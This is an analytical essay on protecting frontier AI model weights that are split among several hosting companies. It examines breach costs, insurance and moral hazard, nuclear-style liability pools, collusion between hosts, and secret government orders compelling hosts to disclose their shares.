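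Estimates of how much a data breach lowers a company's market value are fairly small. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan's *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (2004) found an average loss of 2.1% within two days of the announcement. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang's *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (2006) found a drop of about 0.6%, which soon became too small to distinguish from ordinary price movements. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) found significant losses when attackers took personal financial information, which model weights don't contain.

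A 0.6% fall in share price would take $12 billion off the value of a host worth $2 trillion. Nobody has to collect this penalty, so only the chances of detection and attribution reduce the expected loss. With the earlier figures of 50% and 20%, the host has a 10% chance of being exposed and an expected loss of $1.2 billion, slightly more than its $1 billion half of the proceeds from selling the weights. For a host worth $50 billion, the expected loss is only $30 million. But if the share price recovers within days, as Acquisti and colleagues' results suggest it may, a board that takes a longer view would ignore the drop at either company.

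CrowdStrike's shares recovered slowly. They fell 11% on the day of the outage, from $343 to $305, and were down to about $218 two weeks later. Between February and April 2026, the company bought back shares at an average price of about $366. Among shareholders, only those who sold during the slump lost heavily. Some shareholders sued CrowdStrike's officers and directors on the company's behalf, but courts dismissed those cases in March and April 2026.

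Customers also stayed. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that its annual recurring revenue had grown by 25% to $5.84 billion by July 2026. Snowflake (2026) reports 35% growth in quarterly revenue and a net retention rate of 126%, meaning existing customers spent about a quarter more than a year earlier. Microsoft's revenue rose by 16% in the financial year after the key theft. Each company might have grown faster without its incident, but none lost enough business to worry another large provider. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller bonus because of the company's security failures and received $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million, but his total pay still rose by 63% to $79 million.

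In the summer of 2011, an intruder used the systems of the certificate authority DigiNotar to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google, which somebody used to spy on Gmail users in Iran. Once this became public, browser makers released updates that rejected DigiNotar's certificates. The company went bankrupt about three weeks later.

The difference seems to be how easily customers could leave. A website could buy another company's certificate the same day, and a few browser makers could make DigiNotar's worthless. Moving a government's email away from Microsoft takes years. Hosts of frontier models are more like Microsoft, because a model owner short of computing capacity can't easily replace them, though a small host that sold itself mainly on keeping secrets would be more like DigiNotar.

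Deliberate betrayal could also cost a host far more than being hacked. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied 585 American companies that regulators had accused of misreporting their finances. They estimated that the damage to the companies' reputations was over 7.5 times as large as all the legal penalties combined. A host that sold one customer's weights would presumably alarm its other customers, who also trust it with their data. But regulators had named every company in that sample. If an owner can't tell which two of its three hosts colluded, the innocent one may lose customers too.

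Fear for its reputation also gives a host a reason to hide a leak. DigiNotar's staff discovered the intrusion in July 2011 but told neither the public nor the browser makers, so the spying in Iran continued until a user there reported a warning in late August. In March 2025, Oracle denied that anyone had breached its cloud, then wrote to customers in April that a hacker had taken usernames from two obsolete servers. A host that finds one of its engineers has sold a share would have the same reason to stay silent, and weeks of silence could deprive the owner of the chance to replace the other shares before the thief obtains a second one.

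## Can insurers price and police the custody of weights?

An insurer that would have to pay for a leak has a reason to prevent one. It could inspect how hosts store their shares and charge careless hosts more, rather than wait for a leak that may never be traced. But insurance also shifts the cost of a leak from the host to the insurer, which weakens any penalty meant to deter the host.

### How an insurer can make a host more careful

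*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers sometimes have better information about safety than governments do, and can regulate it better. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists their methods: leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, setting premiums individually, monitoring behaviour, requiring certain precautions and rejecting claims from policyholders who broke the rules.

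Insurance has helped reduce risk in several industries. Fire insurers founded the association that drafts many American fire codes, and car insurers pay for crash tests, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) add the example of the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice data and used it to improve practice, helping to reduce deaths sharply.

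Working against all this is moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. Suppose a host has a 1% chance each year of carelessly causing a leak for which it would owe $500 million. A security control costing $2 million a year would halve that chance. The host's decision depends on its insurance:

- Without insurance, the control saves the host an average of $2.5 million a year, so it is worth buying.
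- If a policy pays everything above the first $50 million, and costs the same with or without the control, the host saves only $250,000. It doesn't buy the control.
- If the insurer can check the control and lowers the premium by the $2.25 million it expects to save in claims, the host again saves $2.5 million and buys it.

Even with perfect inspection, this host takes no more care than it would have taken uninsured. Insurance can increase care when the host couldn't have paid for the full loss itself. An uninsured host with only $100 million in assets would save just $500,000 from the control. If the owner requires it to carry $500 million of cover and the insurer checks the control, the host again has the full $2.5 million incentive. Trout also expects insurers to help with rare disasters, because managers tend to underestimate them.

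### What cyber insurers achieved

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand cyber insurance. It hoped that insurers would spread good computer security the way fire insurers had spread sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that the market grew but did little to improve security.

The main problem was inspection, because insurers mostly rely on questionnaires. A company can truthfully say it encrypts its data while doing it badly. Insurers can't easily tell good security from bad, so most set premiums by revenue and industry, and a company that improves its security may get no discount. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a policy because its customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Travelers discovered this only when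 it investigated a ransomware attack. If a host gave false answers about its share, there might never be a visible attack to prompt anyone to check.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions. Talesh, a law professor who did fieldwork among cyber insurers, describes their risk management services as ineffective and symbolic. Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore, quoted in Schneier's *On Cybersecurity Insurance*, found that insurers rarely wrote basic security procedures into contracts and offered discounts too small to matter much. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued more broadly in 2022 that insurers mostly limit the extra losses that insurance itself encourages. Their examples, as Trout summarises them, include insurers that underpriced risk to win customers and some that helped policyholders avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

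Some evidence suggests that the questionnaires cover the right things. In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers with their records of cyber incidents. Companies that had hardened their systems, for example by switching off functions they didn't need, were less than a fifth as likely to have had an incident. But careful companies probably differ in other ways too, and the comparison doesn't show that insurers made anyone more careful.

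Insurers would know even less about the custody of weights. They usually learn from claims, but no theft of a frontier model has been publicly confirmed. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers of AI systems test them directly instead of waiting for loss data, much as security companies test a network by trying to break in. An insurer could pay testers to try to steal a dummy share from each host. It could also check how long the host keeps its access logs and how many backups it makes.

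Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) reports that the newest models are hard to insure because access is restricted and insurers can't examine them. Restricted access matters less for insuring custody, since an inspector can check how a host guards its share without using the model. The insurer would still need to know roughly what the model was worth.

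### Whose loss the policy covers

**The owner's own loss** is the hardest to insure at full value. A cyber policy normally pays for investigators, lawyers, restoring data and income lost while systems are down. It commonly excludes the lost value of trade secrets, which would be most of the owner's loss from a leak. An owner would need a special policy with an agreed value for the weights. That policy could cover a deliberate sale by the hosts, because the owner had no part in the sale.

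After paying the owner, the insurer can take over the owner's claim against the hosts, a right called subrogation. But it gets no better claim than the owner had, so it must still prove which hosts pooled their shares, and the hosting contract's liability cap still applies.

**The host's liability policy** pays the owner when the host's carelessness causes a leak. Many policies exclude penalties and debts that the policyholder owes only because it agreed to them in a contract, so the insurer might refuse to pay liquidated damages. Deliberate wrongdoing is a more basic exclusion. Section 533 of California's Insurance Code, for example, bars cover for a policyholder's wilful acts. The host may still have cover if a junior engineer steals a share, because policies often apply this exclusion only to senior managers' conduct.

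**Fidelity and surety bonds** protect different parties. A fidelity bond compensates the host for thefts by its staff. Standard American fidelity bond forms cover money, securities and goods, and exclude losses from the disclosure of trade secrets. A surety bond pays the owner, even if the host breached deliberately, and the host must then repay the surety.

| Cover | Who receives the money | Does it normally cover the weights' lost value? | Does it cover a sale by the host's directors? | Who repays the insurer? |
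|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's own loss | Owner | Seldom | Possibly | The hosts, if the insurer can prove the claim |
| Host's liability | Owner | Only if the host is liable for it and no exclusion applies | No | An outside thief, if anyone finds one |
| Fidelity bond | Host | Seldom | No | The employee who stole the share |
| Surety bond | Owner | Up to the provable loss and the bond's limit | Usually | The host |

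A liability insurer may also prefer not to know about a leak. It pays only if somebody proves that its customer was responsible, so an untraced leak costs it nothing. If the owner can trace only one careless leak in ten to the host, the insurer expects better security to save it a tenth of what it would save if every leak were traced, and will offer a tenth of the discount. Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers may avoid collecting detailed incident data because plaintiffs could use it against their customers.

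The owner's insurer has better incentives. It pays when the weights leak, whoever was responsible, and it recovers money only by proving who leaked them. That gives it a reason to inspect hosts and support tracing methods. But it has no contract with the hosts, so the owner would have to negotiate inspection rights for it.

### What the policies leave out

Many cyber insurers exclude attacks by foreign states, which are among the most likely thieves of frontier weights. Lloyd's of London, a large specialist insurance market, has required such an exclusion in standalone cyber policies starting or renewing since 31 March 2023. The required exclusion is fairly narrow, applying to state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. Secretly copying a share is unlikely to stop a country from functioning, though an insurer might argue that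 losing a frontier model harmed national security.

Insurers may also write broader exclusions. One set of model clauses from the Lloyd's Market Association excludes losses from a state's use of computers to disrupt, deny, degrade, manipulate or destroy information. A policyholder could argue that even this wording doesn't apply to copying a file, which does none of these things. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so doubt about who stole the weights, which protects colluding hosts from penalties, would help the owner collect on its policy.

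AI exclusions create another gap in coverage, though a small one for stolen weights. The exclusions apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries and damage to physical property and would rarely have paid for such a theft. Standard exclusions for generative AI became available to American insurers for these policies in January 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups filed for AI exclusions, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April.

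A broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley, which rules out claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, would matter more to a host. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it applies to policies that include errors and omissions cover, which technology companies usually rely on to insure their liability to customers. A company paid to run somebody else's model could find most of its business excluded. The law firm Fenwick warns in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that insurers are narrowing each type of policy independently, so a company may suffer a loss that none of its policies covers.

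### How much cover money can buy

OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS. Capital One had up to $400 million of cyber cover in 2019. A leak that caused $5 billion in losses would be more than ten times any of these limits. By comparison, large companies can buy several billion dollars of property cover.

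The whole cyber insurance market is small next to such a loss. The reinsurer Munich Re estimated worldwide cyber premiums at about $15 billion in 2024. One $5 billion leak would use up a third of that, and insurers need the money for other claims. They also hold capital for bad years, but few would risk much of it on a single model.

Insurers rely on having many customers whose losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 12 frontier models, each with a 1% chance a year of a $5 billion leak. It has to collect $600 million a year to break even on average. The chance of at least one leak each year is 11%, and a single leak would use up more than eight years of premiums. If all 12 models depend on the same few hosts, one security flaw could cause several leaks at once. Covering both the owner and its hosts would make this worse, since the insurer could receive three claims for one leak.

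Trout and colleagues think policies for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. Their lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells such insurance. Fortune (2025) reported the launch of AIUC, which combines insurance with audits and its own safety standard, AIUC-1. By 2026 the standard had 49 controls in six areas, including security and data protection, according to LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. Outside evaluators assess customers every three months, a much closer inspection than a yearly questionnaire.

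None of the new insurance products appears to be designed for stolen weights. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. The closest threat they list is model extraction, which usually means copying a model's abilities by querying it many times. Six products appear to cover it and two exclude it. The comparison relies heavily on marketing material, so it probably overstates what insurers would pay. Cover for extraction also wouldn't necessarily include the theft of a file from a host's disk.

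New AI insurance also doesn't necessarily match the risks that cause losses. In a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents, some of the same researchers found none caused by model drift, the gradual decline of a model's accuracy as conditions change, yet seven insurance products cover it. Drift is easier to insure than theft because the insurer and customer can agree on an accuracy target and measure whether the model meets it.

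### When insurance pays for a disguised sale

Insurers don't knowingly cover deliberate pooling, but they may pay for a sale that the hosts disguise as a theft. In the earlier example, two hosts sell a model for $2 billion, and the owner traces the leak but has only a one-in-five chance of proving a deliberate sale. The hosts owe $5 billion in total if the owner proves it and at most $500 million each otherwise, so their combined expected liability is at most $1.8 billion.

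Now suppose each host has insurance for careless leaks with a $10 million deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays. When the owner can't prove a sale, the insurers pay nearly everything and the hosts lose only $20 million in total. Their expected cost falls to about $1 billion, which makes the sale much more profitable. Their premiums would rise after the claim, but probably not by enough to offset this saving.

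The insurers could refuse to pay if they proved that the hosts had sold the model, but they would need much the same evidence as the owner. Many policies also apply the exclusion for deliberate conduct only after a final court judgment, so a host could keep its cover by settling with the owner first.

An owner can limit this problem by making each host pay a large part of any loss itself. With a $250 million deductible, the two hosts would expect to pay $1.4 billion. This would restore about half of the lost deterrent, and the insurance would still protect the owner against a host that can't pay.

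Some large companies insure themselves through a captive, an insurer they own. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered one. A captive that paid a host's penalty would use the host's own money, so the penalty would deter as much as it would without insurance. But a captive would add no independent inspector, and it would protect the weights' owner only if the host couldn't withdraw the money. Trout would not let companies meet an insurance requirement with a captive alone.

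### The nuclear model

The American nuclear industry has insured against rare but potentially enormous accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each power station must buy $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor plus 5% for legal costs. With roughly 95 reactors, this adds about $15 billion of cover. The operators pay only after an accident, in yearly instalments, so they don't have to lock up the money in advance. CSIS describes the federal government as backing both layers of cover, although the act only commits Congress to review the accident and decide what further compensation to provide.

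Nuclear operators have reason to police one another because each may have to pay for another's accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded an institute to inspect their plants. The institute's ratings affect the premiums they pay to their mutual insurer, which its policyholders own. Private insurers paid about $71 million for Three Mile Island, and no accident has yet required the operators to contribute to the shared layer of coverage.

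Trout recommends a similar scheme for catastrophic AI risks, in which the government would require a few large developers to carry insurance, preferably from a mutual insurer. CSIS reports that Trout and colleagues outline an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

CSIS cautions that regulators know where every reactor is, while companies use AI models in millions of places. This is a good objection to applying the nuclear system to defects in AI models, but a weaker one to applying it to the custody of weights, because a frontier model would have only a few hosts and inspectors could visit their data centres.

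The more serious difference is that hosts can profit from leaking a model, whereas nobody profits from a meltdown. Suppose 15 owners and hosts form a pool. Two of the hosts sell a model for $2 billion, costing its owner $5 billion. Private insurance pays the first $500 million, and each member contributes $300 million towards the rest. The two guilty hosts pay $600 million between them and keep $1.4 billion, even though the pool was certain to learn of the leak. The owner gets its money, but the other members bear most of the cost. To deter the sale, the pool would have to identify the guilty hosts and recover more from them.

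A reactor accident is also hard to hide, whereas a pool for weights would pay nothing for a secret sale that its members never discovered. Catastrophe bonds have the same problem. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how investors would put up money in advance, receive regular payments from a developer, and lose their money if a defined disaster occurred. A model's appearance on a public website could trigger the loss, but a private sale could not. Investors would also be losing money over something the hosts did, which they would have little power to stop.

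A mutual insurer could make collusion easier by giving the security managers of rival hosts a reason to meet regularly. An intruder who gained access to the insurer's files could also learn how every host guards its share. Using separate inspectors for each host would reduce this risk but lose some of the benefit of pooling information.

Government support creates its own moral hazard. Leung and colleagues rank a public backstop as the worst of six possible arrangements for moral hazard, and recommend that policyholders keep part of the loss. CSIS prefers the nuclear system to the federal terrorism insurance programme because companies pay before taxpayers do. It also reports that Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI are exaggerated and expect private insurers to develop a market, as they did for cyber risks. That may happen for ordinary AI mistakes, which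 are numerous and visible, but insurers will have much less to learn from with stolen weights.

Using public money to protect a developer's profits is also hard to justify. The Price-Anderson Act compensates the public, and operators insure their own plants separately. A similar scheme for weights might pay people harmed by misuse of a stolen model and leave the owner to insure against its own lost sales. A government that guaranteed such a scheme would probably want to inspect the hosts, as it inspects reactors. Inspectors with access to two hosts' machines might be able to collect enough shares to rebuild the model.

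## What happens when a government secretly orders a host to disclose?

A government that can order hosts to hand over their shares doesn't need inspectors to collect them. It could order the owner to surrender its complete copy, but then the owner would know. If it instead orders enough hosts to disclose their shares (two, under 2-of-3 sharing) and forbids them to tell anyone, it may get the weights without the owner ever finding out.

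### What the contracts allow

AWS promises secrecy in section 1.4 of its Customer Agreement, except when the law or a binding government order requires disclosure. It also promises to tell the customer about the order, unless doing so would break the law or another order. A host on these terms does not breach its contract by surrendering a share under a valid secret order.

CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI is similar but more detailed. Under section 6(d), either side may disclose the other's confidential information when a court or government body orders it to. The side under order must make commercially reasonable efforts to notify the other, as far as the law permits, and disclose only what its lawyers think the order requires. It isn't liable if it complies after giving the other side "a reasonable amount of time to respond".

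To get that release, a host must give notice and wait for an answer, and a gag order prevents both. OpenAI could therefore argue that the release never takes effect. CoreWeave could answer that the law required it to stay silent, and that it doesn't need the release because the same section reserves its right to disclose. Section 4(a), which covers the files OpenAI stores with CoreWeave, refers to written notice before disclosure and contains no explicit exception for gag orders.

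A court would probably side with the host. Under section 264 of the Restatement, a domestic or foreign government's order can excuse a party from a duty that the order makes impracticable. But the excuse covers only what the order requires, so a host that gave an agency its share after an informal request would have broken its contract.

### Which laws could reach a share

Four laws illustrate how governments keep their demands secret and protect companies that obey:

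| Law | Secrecy | Protection for a host that obeys |
|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act | A court can forbid the host to tell anyone, for as long as the court thinks appropriate | Nobody can sue over a disclosure that follows the order |
| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, section 702 | The host must protect the secrecy of the collection | Courts dismiss lawsuits if the attorney general certifies the order |
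| UK Investigatory Powers Act | The host needs a minister's permission to reveal a notice | Conduct in accordance with a warrant is lawful |
| China's National Intelligence Law | Everyone must keep the intelligence secrets they learn | The state promises to protect those who help |

None of these laws mentions model weights, and no published ruling appears to apply any of them to weights.

Under section 2703 of title 18 of the US Code (2018), investigators with a warrant can make a company that stores or processes customers' data hand over the contents of "any wire or electronic communication" it holds. They don't have to notify the customer. Federal law defines an electronic communication broadly enough to include most transfers of data, so a share that an owner uploads to a host arguably counts as one. But investigators need to show a link to a crime to get a warrant. Prosecutors who thought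 a model was evidence might get one, while an agency that only wanted to use the model probably couldn't.

Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. It lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives, and the legal protection for companies that obey them, continue until the directives expire. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a calculation that collection can run until 17 March 2027. As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to renew the law.

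Section 702 looks unsuitable for taking an American model, because its American owner isn't a lawful target. A foreign developer with shares of its model's weights at two American hosts would be more exposed. No public case has tested whether an agency could use the section to demand a file of numbers rather than somebody's messages.

American law protects companies that assist the government more broadly than it compels them to assist. The US Code's *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government* defines assistance to include handing over any "information relating to a customer". Under the Code's *Procedures for implementing statutory defenses* (2018), a court must dismiss a lawsuit over such assistance if the attorney general certifies either that a qualifying order required it or that the company never gave it. The judge can reject a certificate that lacks substantial evidence, but can't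 reveal which ground applied if the attorney general declares that publicity would harm national security. An owner could therefore sue a host it suspected, lose, and still not know whether the host had given up its share.

### The British notice to Apple

British ministers can give a communications company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to comply with later warrants. They gave one to Apple over Advanced Data Protection, a feature that keeps encryption keys on users' devices so Apple can't read their stored files. Newspapers reported the notice in February 2025, and Apple withdrew the feature from British users that month.

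In August 2025, the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. British officials issued another order in September. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this order covers only British users. A tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

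Throughout this time the government refused to confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected that position and stated that the government had given Apple a notice (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). They haven't yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

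An owner of weights would probably learn less about a secret order than Apple's customers did. In Apple's case, newspapers had sources in the government and millions of people noticed a missing feature, but a host that surrendered a share would go on serving the model as before. The owner also couldn't count on being able to follow its host's legal challenge. Carmichael and colleagues heard part of the Apple case without the campaign groups that had brought a parallel claim, and part without Apple itself. They also quote a letter from two members of the US Congress, who wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice-president and attorney general but not Congress.

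The wording of the British act seems broad enough to cover a share. It defines communications to include "data of any description", and warrants for interfering with equipment can cover other information too. A notice alone would not extract the share, but it might stop a host from keeping it in sealed hardware. The act refers to removing protection that the company, or somebody acting on its behalf, applied. Since the owner splits the weights, a host could argue that it can't be told to undo the splitting, though it might still have to hand over its own share.

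### China's duty to cooperate

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. The duty is not limited to communications, so it covers a share more easily than the American or British statutes do.

Legal experts disagree about what the duty requires. Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, argued in 2018 that Chinese law didn't oblige it to plant back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording mattered less than whether a Chinese company could refuse the state in practice. American developers are unlikely to give a share to a Chinese host, but the article also covers Chinese citizens, who may work for hosts elsewhere. It is unclear how far the article binds them abroad.

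### One host, one order and a $20 billion bond

Suppose host A has posted a $20 billion bond and receives a secret order to disclose its share. If A obeys and the owner later sues, a court will probably excuse A. But a slashing program checks only for evidence that the share left A's custody, so it would seize the bond whether A was obeying the order or acting dishonestly.

American immunity wouldn't stop this, because it blocks lawsuits and the program can take A's money without one. A would have to sue to get the money back, and it couldn't publicly explain why it deserved the money while the gag lasted.

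The owner could add an exception for compelled disclosure, but a program can't judge whether a classified order is genuine. A host that had sold its share could claim that it had received a secret order it wasn't allowed to show anyone. An arbitrator with a security clearance might be able to check, if the government cooperated. Britain's long refusal to confirm that it had issued Apple's notice suggests that a government might not cooperate.

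The bond would at least give A a financial reason to challenge the order in court. Suppose there is a 1% chance that usable proof emerges after A complies, so that A's expected loss is $200 million. If a legal challenge costs $5 million and has a 10% chance of success, it saves A $20 million on average, so A should bring it. Even a 3% chance of success would be enough. Without the bond, A would have little financial reason to fight, because its contract already excuses compliance.

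That incentive ends once A loses in court. In 2008, when Yahoo resisted orders under the law that preceded section 702, the US government sought a fine of $250,000 a day, doubling every week. At that rate, A's total fines would pass $200 million in the seventh week and the whole $20 billion in the fourteenth. A would obey, and from then on the bond would only punish it for obeying.

A would therefore charge for the risk in advance. If it expects a 2% chance of an order each year and a 1% chance that proof follows, the expected cost is $4 million a year. If proof always followed, the expected cost would be $400 million a year. A therefore has a reason to want orders to stay secret even after the law allows it to speak, because telling the owner could cost it the bond.

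An owner could fix this by promising to return the bond to any host that reports an order as soon as it legally can and proves that the order was genuine. A host that obeyed an order would then have a reason to report it, while a host that sold its share would have no order to show. The bond would stay in escrow until the gag ended, but some gags never end, so an honest host's money could be locked up for years.

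Under a snitching scheme, an agency that compelled two hosts and combined what they handed over would also hold the proof that either host needs to take the other's bond. It could then threaten to give one host that proof if the other resisted its next order.

### How often providers resist and win

Few challenges to American intelligence orders are public. Yahoo lost its challenge in 2008, and the appeals court upheld the decision. ACLU's *2014 FISC Opinion* describes another company that refused directives under section 702 until the surveillance court ordered it to comply.

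The best-known victory, and the most relevant to hosts, came in 2022, when the surveillance court decided that an unnamed company wasn't an "electronic communication service provider", so the government couldn't compel its help under section 702. The appeal court agreed in 2023. Sources quoted in NCJA's *Privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill* say the company ran a data centre service, which doesn't itself let customers send or receive messages.

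The win didn't last. The appeal judges had pointed out that Congress could update the law, according to Haska (2024), and in April 2024 it did. The definition now includes any service provider with access to equipment that stores or transmits communications, or that might be used to. The Brennan Center explains that officials deliberately proposed broad wording to hide what kind of company had won. Similarly, after Microsoft won an appeal in 2016 over a warrant for emails stored in Ireland, Congress changed the law in 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule.

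These cases don't give a success rate, because courts may have sealed others. The number of section 702 targets, an estimated 349,823 in 2025, doesn't help either, because one directive can cover many targets. Smaller disputes can also end in the provider's favor without a ruling. In 2013, Microsoft challenged a secret FBI demand for information about a business customer, and the FBI withdrew it. An agency that wanted a share of model weights might likewise withdraw its demand rather than risk a ruling that the law doesn't cover weights.

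### Terms an owner could ask for

Any challenge to a secret order has to come from the host, because the owner doesn't know about it. CoreWeave must help OpenAI seek a protective order and challenge an order that suspends the service, but these promises are of little use if OpenAI never hears of the order. The European Union's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad go further, requiring the recipient to review the legality of each order, challenge it where there are reasonable grounds, and seek a waiver of any ban on disclosing it. An owner could copy these duties into a hosting contract and agree to pay the legal costs, but it couldn't check the host's efforts until the ban ended.

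A warrant canary is a regular statement that a company has received no secret orders. If the company stops publishing it, readers can guess that an order has arrived. Apple stated in its 2013 transparency report that it had never received one type of secret order, then left the sentence out of later reports. A large cloud company probably receives secret orders about some customer all the time, so an owner of weights would learn nothing from a general canary. A private canary that covered only the owner's share would be informative, but for that reason a judge might treat its disappearance as a breach of the gag order. American law is unsettled on whether a court can make a company keep publishing a false statement.

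If the canary did work, the owner could replace all the shares before the government obtained a second one. Replacing them every day would provide much of the same protection without any warning, but it wouldn't help if the government served orders on two hosts at once.

A host could also promise to tell the owner when a gag expires. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2705, the court sets the length of the gag. Microsoft said in a 2016 lawsuit that it had received nearly 2,600 secrecy orders in 18 months, more than two thirds of them with no end date. The Justice Department has since told prosecutors to seek no more than a year in most cases. After a year, the model may have lost most of its value. The notice would come too late to protect that model, but the owner could still choose different hosts for the next one.

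The right to leave is useful only if the owner can act on suspicion. AWS's standard terms let a customer close its account at any time for any reason. But OpenAI would need to prove a material breach to leave CoreWeave, and a lawful disclosure probably isn't one. Deleting the share may not help, because American investigators can require a provider to preserve evidence for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek an order.

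An owner has more control over which governments can give orders to its hosts. If no government can compel two of the three hosts, no single government can rebuild the weights by legal order. The hosts themselves, not just their machines, would have to come from different countries, since American law applies to data that an American provider controls anywhere in the world. Allied governments could still pool what they obtained. An owner who instead chose two American hosts, to keep every coalition within reach of American trade secret law, would let the US government obtain the model with two orders.
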